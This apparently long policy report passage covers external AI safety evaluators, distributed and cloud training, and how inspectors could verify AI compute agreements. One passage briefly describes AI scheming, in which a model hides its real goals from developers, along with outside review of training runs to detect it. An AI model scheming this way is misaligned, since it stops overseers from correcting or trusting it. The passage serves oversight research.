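A broader commitment came in September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia. They promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December they agreed to the following deadlines:

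- By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit has not started. Promising to hire an auditor also commits a company to much less than Anthropic's promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

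Five of the six signatories have their headquarters in the Bay Area, including Nvidia, in Santa Clara. SpaceX is the exception.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. It therefore does not give auditors access to Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, even though Anthropic, the centre's main known user, signed.

In November, Amodei (2026) called for a frontier AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for it, separate from testing and auditing. California's AB 1, introduced the following month, would require large developers to have embedded evaluators.

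### How much assurance these arrangements give

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels are a rough way to compare the arrangements. Each level describes how confident outsiders can be in an audit's conclusions. That confidence depends on what the auditors can see and how much they have to rely on the company's word.

The first of the four levels involves a few weeks of limited reading, testing and interviews. Brundage and colleagues propose it as a baseline for frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The third requires deeper and more continuous access than the second. The fourth includes short-notice inspections and is not yet feasible.

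METR's assessment of research speed probably falls between the first and second levels. The evaluators spent eleven weeks on it and read extensive private records, which goes beyond the first level. But they studied only one subject and ran no tests on unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline their requests. The four-company pilot is harder to place because it gave METR direct access to internal models, which the later assessment did not, but METR got most of its information about the companies from the companies themselves.

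Anthropic's embedded team could reach the second level across a wider range of subjects, and its continuing access resembles the third. Which level it reaches will depend on what the evaluators check. An evaluator could spend a year in a developer's office seeing only documents the developer selected, and learn much less than a colleague in another country with full access to the computing logs.

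None of these arrangements comes close to the fourth level. The evaluators are there at the developer's invitation and work largely from records the developer creates. Anthropic also can't give them the right to arrive unannounced at a data centre someone else owns.

### What part location played

METR's location in Berkeley was convenient because its staff can reach Anthropic or OpenAI by train in about half an hour. Redwood Research, which supplied the other evaluator for the OpenAI project, is also in Berkeley. An evaluator can work at a developer's office for three weeks while living at home.

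Being local probably saved the evaluators a modest amount. The assessment of research speed took 2.5 people eleven weeks, or about 138 working days, which would cost $193,000 at the day rate in the earlier worked example. Three people from another city could have held fifteen interviews in two visits, for about $15,000 in travel, or by video with no travel cost. Flying in every week would have added about $69,000, roughly a quarter of the resulting total, but reading records would not have required weekly visits.

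Brinsa reports that METR looked at informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat system, in which staff voted with emoji on how much AI helped them. Anyone with a login could have seen the polls. On average, staff said the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Being in the office may help more with things that nobody planned to discuss. An evaluator at the next desk may notice that a team is worried about a training run, or hear about an incident before anyone writes it down. That could be valuable for reporting incidents, which is one of the duties on Amodei's list. The published findings contain no clear example yet, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the embedded team is only about two months old.

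A developer worried about leaks may insist that evaluators work in its offices, and a security incident at METR gives developers some reason for caution. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

SecureBio is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about 4,300 km from San Francisco. Anthropic chose it anyway, presumably because few organisations know as much about biological risks. Testing whether a model gives dangerous biological advice consists largely of asking it questions, which specialists can do from Massachusetts. Comparing SecureBio with METR would reveal little about the effect of distance, because their subjects are so different. A more informative test would give two METR teams the same questions and the same access, with one team working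 in the building and the other connecting from elsewhere.

Governments had started opening offices near technology companies well before this. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, with an office in Silicon Valley, and the European Union opened an office in San Francisco in 2022. Both were mainly diplomatic posts, for explaining policy and keeping in touch with companies. The later American and British plans for San Francisco focused more on testing and recruitment, but those offices too would become bases for inspections only if a law or an agreement let their staff into developers' premises.

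Public bodies can also pay for expertise that is already near the developers. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute is one of its funders. These arrangements let European and British officials learn from people who have seen inside several companies, but don't give them access to Anthropic's records.

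### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026, before the embedded team started, the writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too dependent on the companies' consent and too close socially to their staff.

The complaint about size is largely right. METR lists 27 technical staff, and placing six evaluators at each of the five leading developers would take 30, with nobody left for its other research. Money is probably less of an obstacle. Thirty specialists would cost about $9.2 million a year at the rate used earlier, and METR reports raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, though it has plans for that money and top AI researchers may cost much more. Clustering helps a small organisation somewhat, because one specialist can split a week between two companies. But six people still can't follow everything at a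 company with thousands of employees.

METR's account supports the complaint about consent. In the four-company pilot, any participant could have withdrawn without the public finding out, until it approved the release of its private information. METR writes that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

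To its credit, METR disclosed all this, and it stands by its conclusions. The companies also had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But even with disclosure, an evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to be gentle. A bank examiner doesn't need the bank's invitation to return.

Social closeness is harder to assess. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and promises to disclose conflicts of interest that it cannot remove, though it does accept large amounts of free model use from developers. These rules don't cover friendships, ties to former colleagues or hopes of a future job, all of which are common in the Bay Area's AI community. Inspectors who lived in Chicago would have fewer such ties, though they might form them after a few months of working alongside a company's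 staff.

Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. It also refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should review training runs for signs of scheming, in which a model hides its real goals from its developers. A developer knows its own training runs far better than a visitor could, but few developers have a commercial reason to develop expertise in scheming. An outside group could do so and spread the effort over several companies. Apollo Research cautions that this works only if such reviews become normal practice, rather than a favour from one developer. Normal practice would also make the evaluator less dependent on any single company's goodwill.

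Evaluators disagree about how much evidence the public needs. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could read a developer's sensitive records and report only the conclusion. This would support the developer's claims without exposing its secrets. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify cleanly and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If evaluators publish only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was competent or biased in the company's favor.

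Cotra has the better argument while the science is this unsettled. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because other accountants know roughly what tests the auditor ran. AI evaluators have no comparable standard, and METR's team did not fully agree even after seeing the same private evidence. Yet METR admitted that the November assessment, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

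A second evaluator could reduce that reliance without making the evidence public. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If METR recorded its tests carefully, Anthropic could let a team from outside the Bay Area rerun them on the same unredacted data. That team would have fewer friends at the company and could do most of the work from outside San Francisco.

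## What distributed and cloud-based training does to site inspection

Developers traditionally trained each large model in a single data centre, so inspectors had one obvious building to visit. Engineers can now divide a run between distant sites, and many developers rent chips from cloud providers that keep their own records. Both changes reduce what an inspector can learn from visiting one data centre. The developer's offices become more useful by comparison, because staff there still plan and direct the run.

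### Why training stayed in one building

Training a large model takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more. At each step, the chips split a batch of data, and each calculates how the model's parameters should change to fit its portion. The chips then combine their results and update the parameters before starting the next step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips may need to exchange updates several times a second. Short, fast cables inside a data centre can keep up with this, but over a slow long-distance link, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

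Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and an update takes 2 bytes for each. One full exchange is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If two data centres exchange updates at every step, and a step takes ten seconds, the link between them has to carry 160 gigabits a second. If they exchange updates only once every 100 steps, the average falls to 1.6 gigabits a second. The last column of the table shows the share of time the chips would spend computing if they stopped work during each exchange and the link carried 10 gigabits a second, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses as the speed of a business internet connection.

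| Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | Average rate needed | Time spent computing on a 10-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 160 gigabits a second | 6% |
| 10 | 100 seconds | 16 gigabits a second | 38% |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 1.6 gigabits a second | 86% |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 0.32 gigabits a second | 97% |

(The table ignores compression, which would lower the rates, and protocol overhead, which would raise them.)

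### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for *H* steps. It then calculates how far every parameter has moved since the last exchange, and the sites average these movements. For *M* sites,

average change = (1/*M*) × sum over sites of (old shared value − site's new value).

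If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96, the average change is (0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.07. Subtracting this from 1.00 gives both sites a new shared value of 0.93. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier changes forward. Its inventors found that adding momentum worked much better than plain averaging.

The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so combining them loses some of the benefit of training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss as the tradeoff for cutting communication by a factor of about *H*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that using eight sites instead of one loses about a third of the training compute.

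DiLoCo lowers the average load on a link but not the peak. In the example above, a site that had to send its 200 gigabytes within a single ten-second step would still need 160 gigabits a second. Streaming DiLoCo, a version from 2025, splits the model into pieces and sends them at different times. With 100 pieces of 2 gigabytes each, the site could send one per step and never need more than 1.6 gigabits a second. The chips can keep computing while a piece is being sent.

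Even then, one slow or broken site could hold up the others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes most of this waiting. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed and sends updates to a central program, the syncer, which holds the shared model. The syncer combines updates from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the result.

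In a simulation with eight data centres, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. In real training runs, the models' average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The loss that Epoch AI estimated for older versions may therefore be largely avoidable, at least with eight learners. But the largest model in the comparisons had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. A method from other researchers, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), loosens the connection between sites further by letting their copies of the model differ slightly, which also makes training less sensitive to failed connections.

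Google has a reason to use such methods even on a single campus, because they keep training productive when chips fail. If each chip failed once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. In Google's simulations of a cluster that size, a conventional system that could continue without failed chips did useful work 58% of the time, while a system with eight learners did so 88% of the time. A developer that adopted the method for reliability could probably move one of its learners to another state later with little extra engineering.

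The list of sites can also change during a run. The Google team started one experiment with four learners and added up to twelve more whenever spare chips became available, as might happen at night. The run finished in 62% of the usual time. A list of sites given to an inspector at the start of such a run could be out of date the same day.

### One company linking its own data centres

Large companies have already trained models across multiple sites. In a test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips split between two data centres roughly 1,000 km apart, at over 96% of the speed it achieved in a single one. Google has also done this outside tests. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and *multicluster training*, a set of engineering notes, cites Google's statement that it trained Gemini at more than one site.

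Some of these sites are close enough together that an inspector could drive between them in a day. SemiAnalysis described three Google campuses about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, with a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, and expected all four to form a single gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model over much longer distances, across four US regions, according to Douillard. The run used links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second and was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft wants to link its large data centres, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, for the same purpose. This plan is weaker evidence than a finished run, but it suggests Google isn't alone in planning to train across regions.

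A company with enough money may not need to reduce communication between sites. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical training run that would use 10 gigawatts, about eight times the power of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Its 23 sites would be near existing gas power plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, and would be joined by 4,800 km of new fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would exchange updates after each training step, which would take about five seconds.

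At 2 bytes per parameter, an update is 1.15 million gigabits. A link carrying 6 million gigabits a second could send it in about 0.19 seconds, and the signal would take about 0.02 seconds more to travel through the fibre. The exchange would add less than 5% to each step, or at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

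Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one. With multiple sites, the long network links can fail, the software is more complicated, and companies have to deal with many local authorities. Epoch expects companies to split the largest projects, those above 10 gigawatts, into sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

An inspecting agency could afford to travel to so many sites. At the prices in the earlier worked example, sending four people to one campus costs $10,000 in travel, so sending four to each of 23 sites would cost $230,000. Checking every site on the same day would be harder because it would take 92 inspectors, and a state agency would also need permission to enter sites in several other states.

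This design would also help inspectors in some ways. Every site would hold a full copy of the model, so an inspector with the right access could examine the weights at any of them. The extra copies would also give thieves more sites to target. The sites would be hard to hide because they would be large and joined by thousands of kilometres of new cable. Epoch AI argues that governments can track compute fairly easily as long as a few big companies keep it in large data centres, even if dedicated fibre connects many of those centres.

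### Many owners joining over the internet

A training run with many small owners would be much harder to inspect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that train across their own clusters and communities that train models over the internet with no central point of control. The community projects are still far behind the frontier.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest collaborative run of this kind. The table compares it with two earlier runs over the internet and with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The compute estimates assume six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), a common rule of thumb. The last column compares each estimate with the roughly 5 × 10²⁶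 operations that Epoch AI's figures imply for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of in 2025.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU score | Operations | Gap to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times |
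| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 8.4 × 10²³ | 600 times |

Covenant-72B improved on its predecessors. Its participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, was 82.1%. Covenant-72B's participants compressed each update more than 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, and Nous Research, which trained it, presents the run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* mostly as proof that the method works.

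Models from distributed training are still far behind frontier models. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares Covenant-72B to models that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B's training run had at most 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight chips, while Colossus 1, the Memphis site that Anthropic rents, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained its later and larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

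Epoch AI found that the compute used in projects that train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are probably solvable, but doubts that these projects will gather enough chips this decade.

It compares them with two other networks of volunteers or independent owners. At its peak, Folding@home, which used donated computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That would exceed the threshold for a frontier model in California's proposed AB 1, but not the one in SB 53. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a frontier training run at the end of 2025. But Bitcoin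 pays its participants well, and a training project would have to offer a similar reward.

Adding participants makes distributed training less efficient. If every eight-fold increase in participants raises the compute needed by half, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site. To match a data centre with 300,000 H100-equivalents, the participants would need 180 each, or 1.8 million in total. That total is about 11% of all the AI compute Epoch AI counted in the world at the end of 2025. Google's newer method may reduce the extra compute needed, but its team trained with at most 16 learners.

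If such a network did reach the frontier, site visits would be a poor way to oversee it. Sending four inspectors to each of 10,000 sites would cost $100 million in travel alone, and many of the sites would be abroad.

Inspectors could instead look at how the network coordinates its work. Even Covenant-72B was partly centralised. Covenant AI designed the model, chose its data and adjusted the training settings when progress stalled. Participants uploaded their updates to storage run by a single company, Cloudflare, and a validator program decided which updates to use. A blockchain recorded the accounts that took part, but accounts can change hands, so Lidin and colleagues can say only that there were at least 70 participants. An inspector could learn a lot about the run from these records and still not know who owned the chips.

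### Rented chips and divided records

When a developer rents chips, two companies hold the evidence an inspector might look for about a training run. The developer has the code, the training logs and control of the weights. The cloud provider keeps records of the hardware and knows which customer rented which machines, for how long and at what price, but it may know little about what the customer was computing.

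| Question | Developer's records | Cloud provider's records |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model, and what data did the developer use? | Code, data lists, training logs | Usually little |
| Did the model pass its safety tests before release? | Test results and approvals | Usually nothing |
| Who is renting a large block of chips? | Contract | Contract, payments, account details |
| Do the declared runs account for all the rented chips? | What each job was for | Total chip time supplied |
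| Did the developer stop a run after an official order? | Logs showing when the job ended | Whether the machines went idle or took on other work |

Answering the last two questions requires both companies' records. Suppose a provider bills a developer for 10,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the developer's logs account for 6.7 million. The other 500,000 could be idle machines, failed jobs or an undeclared run. The bill helps an inspector find the gap, but the inspector would need the developer's logs and staff to explain it.

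A cloud provider's separate records also make it harder for a developer to falsify its own, provided the two companies are independent. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, so it holds both sets of records. A provider may also hesitate to report a valuable customer, which Anthropic is for SpaceX.

An agency that uses cloud providers' records has less reason to base inspectors in San Francisco. Amazon and Microsoft have their head offices near Seattle, and an agency could obtain their usage and billing data electronically. The small number of companies that own AI compute helps more than their location, because an agency could cover most of the world's AI compute through five record systems, wherever the companies kept them.

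Governments could require cloud providers to verify the identity of anyone renting a large amount of compute, much as banks verify account holders, and to keep usage records for a fixed period. This would help most with organisations that regulators have never heard of, including participants in internet training projects who rent their chips. It would add little for the best-known developers, whom officials can already identify. Regulators would still have to ask what the chips were doing, because an identity check would only reveal who was paying for them.

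US federal policy on tracking compute has weakened. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that President Biden's executive order on AI set one threshold for models, at 10²⁶ training operations, and another for data centres, based on their maximum computing capacity. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A threshold applied to each data centre separately in any case poorly suits a training run that spans several.

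California's SB 53 places its duties on companies that train models, so a provider that only rents out chips does not count as a developer under the law. The proposed SB 27 would require compute accounts, and anyone verifying them could use the provider's bills to find machines missing from the developer's logs. California could make that easier by requiring developers to secure access to those bills in their rental contracts.

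### What inspectors can still learn from an office

Distributed training most weakens rules that limit training itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a ban on very large runs. Inspectors enforcing it may have to monitor relatively small data centres too, because several sites with a few thousand chips each might together carry out a large run. Splitting work between sites generally makes undeclared activity harder to find, and governments would need to know where the chips are as well as where the biggest buildings are.

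According to the report, large training runs will probably stay in a few big data centres if governments do not restrict them, because training is more efficient that way. Inspection would be harder under a strict ban, because violators would have a reason to accept the lower efficiency of spreading training across many sites. Checks on whether a known company follows its safety policy are much less affected, because the company gains little by scattering its chips.

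An office visit may become more valuable as a company spreads a training run across more sites. Staff need records from every site to decide which data centres join the run, watch its progress and deal with failures. In Google's system, each learner sends the syncer a count of the steps it has taken and the data it has processed. The system can also log events in enough detail to replay a run exactly. An inspector with access to these records could see how much work each site had reported without visiting any of them.

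The inspector would still have to check the records against the hardware. If one of 23 sites had false records, a team that visited five at random would have a 22% chance of including it, and a team that visited ten would have a 43% chance. A team could do better by choosing sites where the developer's logs don't match the provider's bills, which is another reason to collect both before travelling.

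Staff can also provide evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. A run across many sites probably involves more engineers, technicians and contractors than a run on one campus, so more people could notice something wrong. The engineers who understand the whole run may well work in the developer's main office rather than at the data centres, where technicians know about the machines they work on.

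The people directing a training run won't necessarily be in San Francisco. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) describes an experimental system in which control software in Frankfurt managed chips in Quebec and Atlanta. The engineers using such a system could be in a fourth city. The geographic clustering of developers helps inspectors only if the developers keep those engineers in one place. Anthropic already advertises compute jobs in New York, Seattle and San Francisco.

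### From training models to running them

A growing share of the work that makes models more capable involves running them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model to favour the better ones. The chips that produce the attempts don't have to exchange updates at every step. They need an updated copy of the model from time to time, and Epoch AI notes that a copy two to five steps old is often good enough.

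Reinforcement learning is easy to spread across sites. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, using attempts at problems generated by more than 800 groups of chips across the internet. The chips producing the attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Epoch AI expects much of the work in its hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster to be of this kind too, and treats conventional training as the hardest case for distant sites.

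An inspector in a data centre could easily confuse training with serving customers. Chips generating attempts for reinforcement learning run a model, just as they do when answering customers' questions. The difference is what the developer does with the output, and to find that out the inspector would need to check the developer's logs and ask its staff.

Whether a law covers a model also depends on what the law counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to update a model and, as in INTELLECT-2, four times as many to produce the attempts. The total is 1.5 × 10²⁶. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover the model if it counted both kinds of work, but not if it counted only the updates.

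Caputo argues that laws built on large training runs could become less effective if models gain capability by computing for longer on each question. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Much of the extra computing would happen after training, so the threshold would miss it. Caputo also expects more companies to reach the frontier once they no longer need enormous training runs, and regulators would then lose the advantage of having only a few companies to watch.

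Part of Caputo's case is out of date. Writing in January 2025, Caputo relied on reports that pretraining, the initial training of a model, was yielding diminishing returns as models grew. Developers have since kept building bigger data centres. Their chips also run models, so the growth doesn't prove that pretraining still improves models as much as it did. But it does suggest that the most capable models still need resources that few companies have. The argument about running models holds up better because, even if pretraining keeps improving models, an inspector who measured only pretraining would miss much of what a developer can do with them.

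Rules could cover how developers use their models internally, including how many copies are working on research and what they are permitted to do. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's own systems, where METR has already examined the monitoring of AI agents. Caputo recommends more transparency, along with attention to data, the compute used to run models, and new algorithms. A provider's bills can help inspectors check the compute. Inspectors would have to assess the algorithms by talking to the researchers who develop them and reading their code, because they couldn't get this information by visiting a data centre.

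## What designs for verifying AI agreements say about visiting sites

No inspector has yet entered an AI data centre to check an agreement between governments, so anyone planning such visits has to rely on design studies of what inspectors could examine and how a government might cheat. Several of these studies assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on secret AI development and billions more on hiding it, a tougher opponent than a Californian regulator would face.

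*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, by checking that a model came from the training run its developer reported and that its test results are genuine. They also have to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, whether at known data centres or hidden ones. Site visits can help with all of this except finding hidden data centres.

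### Inspecting a data centre step by step

An inspection starts with a declaration, in which each country registers where its AI chips are, who owns them and how many each site holds. The country updates this registry whenever chips move. A site its owner has reported this way is a declared site. US export records would be a poor substitute because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, they show how many chips a buyer has received in total, but not how many are in a particular building today.

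In their early account of these inspections, Wasil and colleagues allowed for routine visits, permanent monitoring by inspectors who stay on site, and short-notice visits when a government suspects cheating. Whichever kind it is, the inspectors compare the declaration with the hardware. Checking every chip at a large site would take weeks, so they would count the racks and check the serial numbers of a random sample. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* chips reveals it is

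chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to check for a 95% chance of detection. It assumes that four inspectors work separately and that each check takes five minutes, an invented figure.

| Share of declared chips missing | Chips to check | Time for a team of four |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About an hour |
| 1% | 299 | About six hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About eight working days |

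The number of chips inspectors need to sample barely depends on the size of the site. A campus with 500,000 chips needs about the same sample as one with 50,000, so a country that keeps its chips in a few big data centres is much easier to inspect.

Sampling can miss some kinds of cheating. An owner could bring in chips from another site the day before a visit. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both sites at once or by watching the doors. Sampling the declared chips also can't reveal undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors would have to open rooms missing from the floor plan and compare the declared number of chips with the building's power and cooling.

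The next step is to read the activity logs to find out what the chips have been doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, calls this compute accounting. The owner lists every job, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the owner must then show that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a site has 20,000 H100 chips, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can match 97% of that time to permitted jobs, 432,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is enough for 6 × 10²³ operations. If training runs above 10²⁵ operations were banned, one site's unexplained time in a month would be too little for a forbidden run, but seventeen such sites would together have enough. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps across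 a whole country, because a clean result at one data centre doesn't rule out a forbidden run spread across several.

The logs could also be false. Inspectors could check them by rerunning a sample of the listed jobs and comparing the results, but they would need a computing cluster that both governments trusted not to leak code or data. They could also use automatic classifiers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators trying to disguise their work.

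Finally, inspectors check the seals and cameras that have guarded the site since their last visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, puts uniquely numbered seals on containers and checks them for tampering at the next inspection. It also uses cameras in tamper-evident housings. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in a data centre within view of another, so that anyone who interfered with one would appear on the other. They also suggest laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, because a cheat would have to fake two kinds of evidence at once.

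### The cost of watching between visits

Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce limits on AI computing. Ansari rates only one of the six verification methods, physical inspection, as fully deployable today. But inspection takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors could watch a site continuously if a government paid for enough of them. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,760, so keeping one inspector on site around the clock takes five people. At the $308,000 a year per inspector used earlier, that is about $1.5 million per site. Covering the 99 data centres on Epoch AI's map would take 495 people and cost about $152 million a year. The map includes less than half of the world's AI compute.

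*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, would require continuous verification at declared clusters of chips, using some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and features built into the chips. If these did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods would be used to confirm that they stayed off. Someone on site would find this much easier than checking what running chips are doing, because they can tell that a rack has no power without understanding any code.

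Existing agencies would struggle to pay for constant visits. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the US export-control agency in the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully cover the agency's work. They therefore propose starting with cheaper checks and sending people only when something looks wrong.

In one of those checks, the agency picks a chip's serial number at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate for inspection. An owner who had smuggled the chip to another country would probably miss the deadline. This should cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

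Another check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the top of that range, the servers would cost as much as round-the-clock inspectors at eight data centres. But the method works only when a chip is running on a network, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

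Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, none of which is a routine site visit. The first uses security features inside the chips. The second adds taps that copy the data passing between chips, and the third adds sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could eventually verify compliance alone, so a government that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

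The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these would work against loyal employees who are good at lying. The chip features and added devices still need substantial research. The devices would reduce the number of visits, but people would still have to install them in each data centre and check them for tampering.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

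A government could break an agreement by keeping its declared sites compliant and training a model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should guard against this mainly by tracking chips from the factory, rather than searching for secret data centres.

They first argue that distributed training would let twenty sites with 5,000 chips each do the work of one site with 100,000. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a determined state could afford it. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Colossus 2 uses about 200 times as much. The work chips can do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in three years a site with the same computing power might need only 1.5 megawatts.

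Searching every building that could hold such a site would be a huge job. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, and think a threshold of 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands. Most would contain no AI chips. In 2024, non-AI work used more than 80% of data centres' power, though AI's share is probably larger now. Some buildings would also house classified government networks, which few states would open to foreign inspectors.

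Chips are easier to follow because fewer than twenty factories make the advanced ones. If inspectors know how many chips the factories have produced, they can calculate

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips counted at declared sites − chips confirmed destroyed.

The calculation gives an upper limit on hidden computing power, even if nobody knows where it is. It will be least reliable for chips that left the factory before anyone kept a registry. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, enough to fill 132 sites with 5,000 each. Inspectors could learn from factory records that these chips exist, but they would still have to find them.

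Intelligence agencies would do much of that searching. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for heat in satellite images, unusual electricity use, suspicious imports and large payments for hardware. A government could try to avoid detection by building underground, releasing the heat into a lake, putting the data centre inside a power plant, or buying through shell companies. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

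After missing Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA began using a broad range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities to plan its inspections. An AI inspectorate would probably have to do the same.

### Inspecting only the largest clusters

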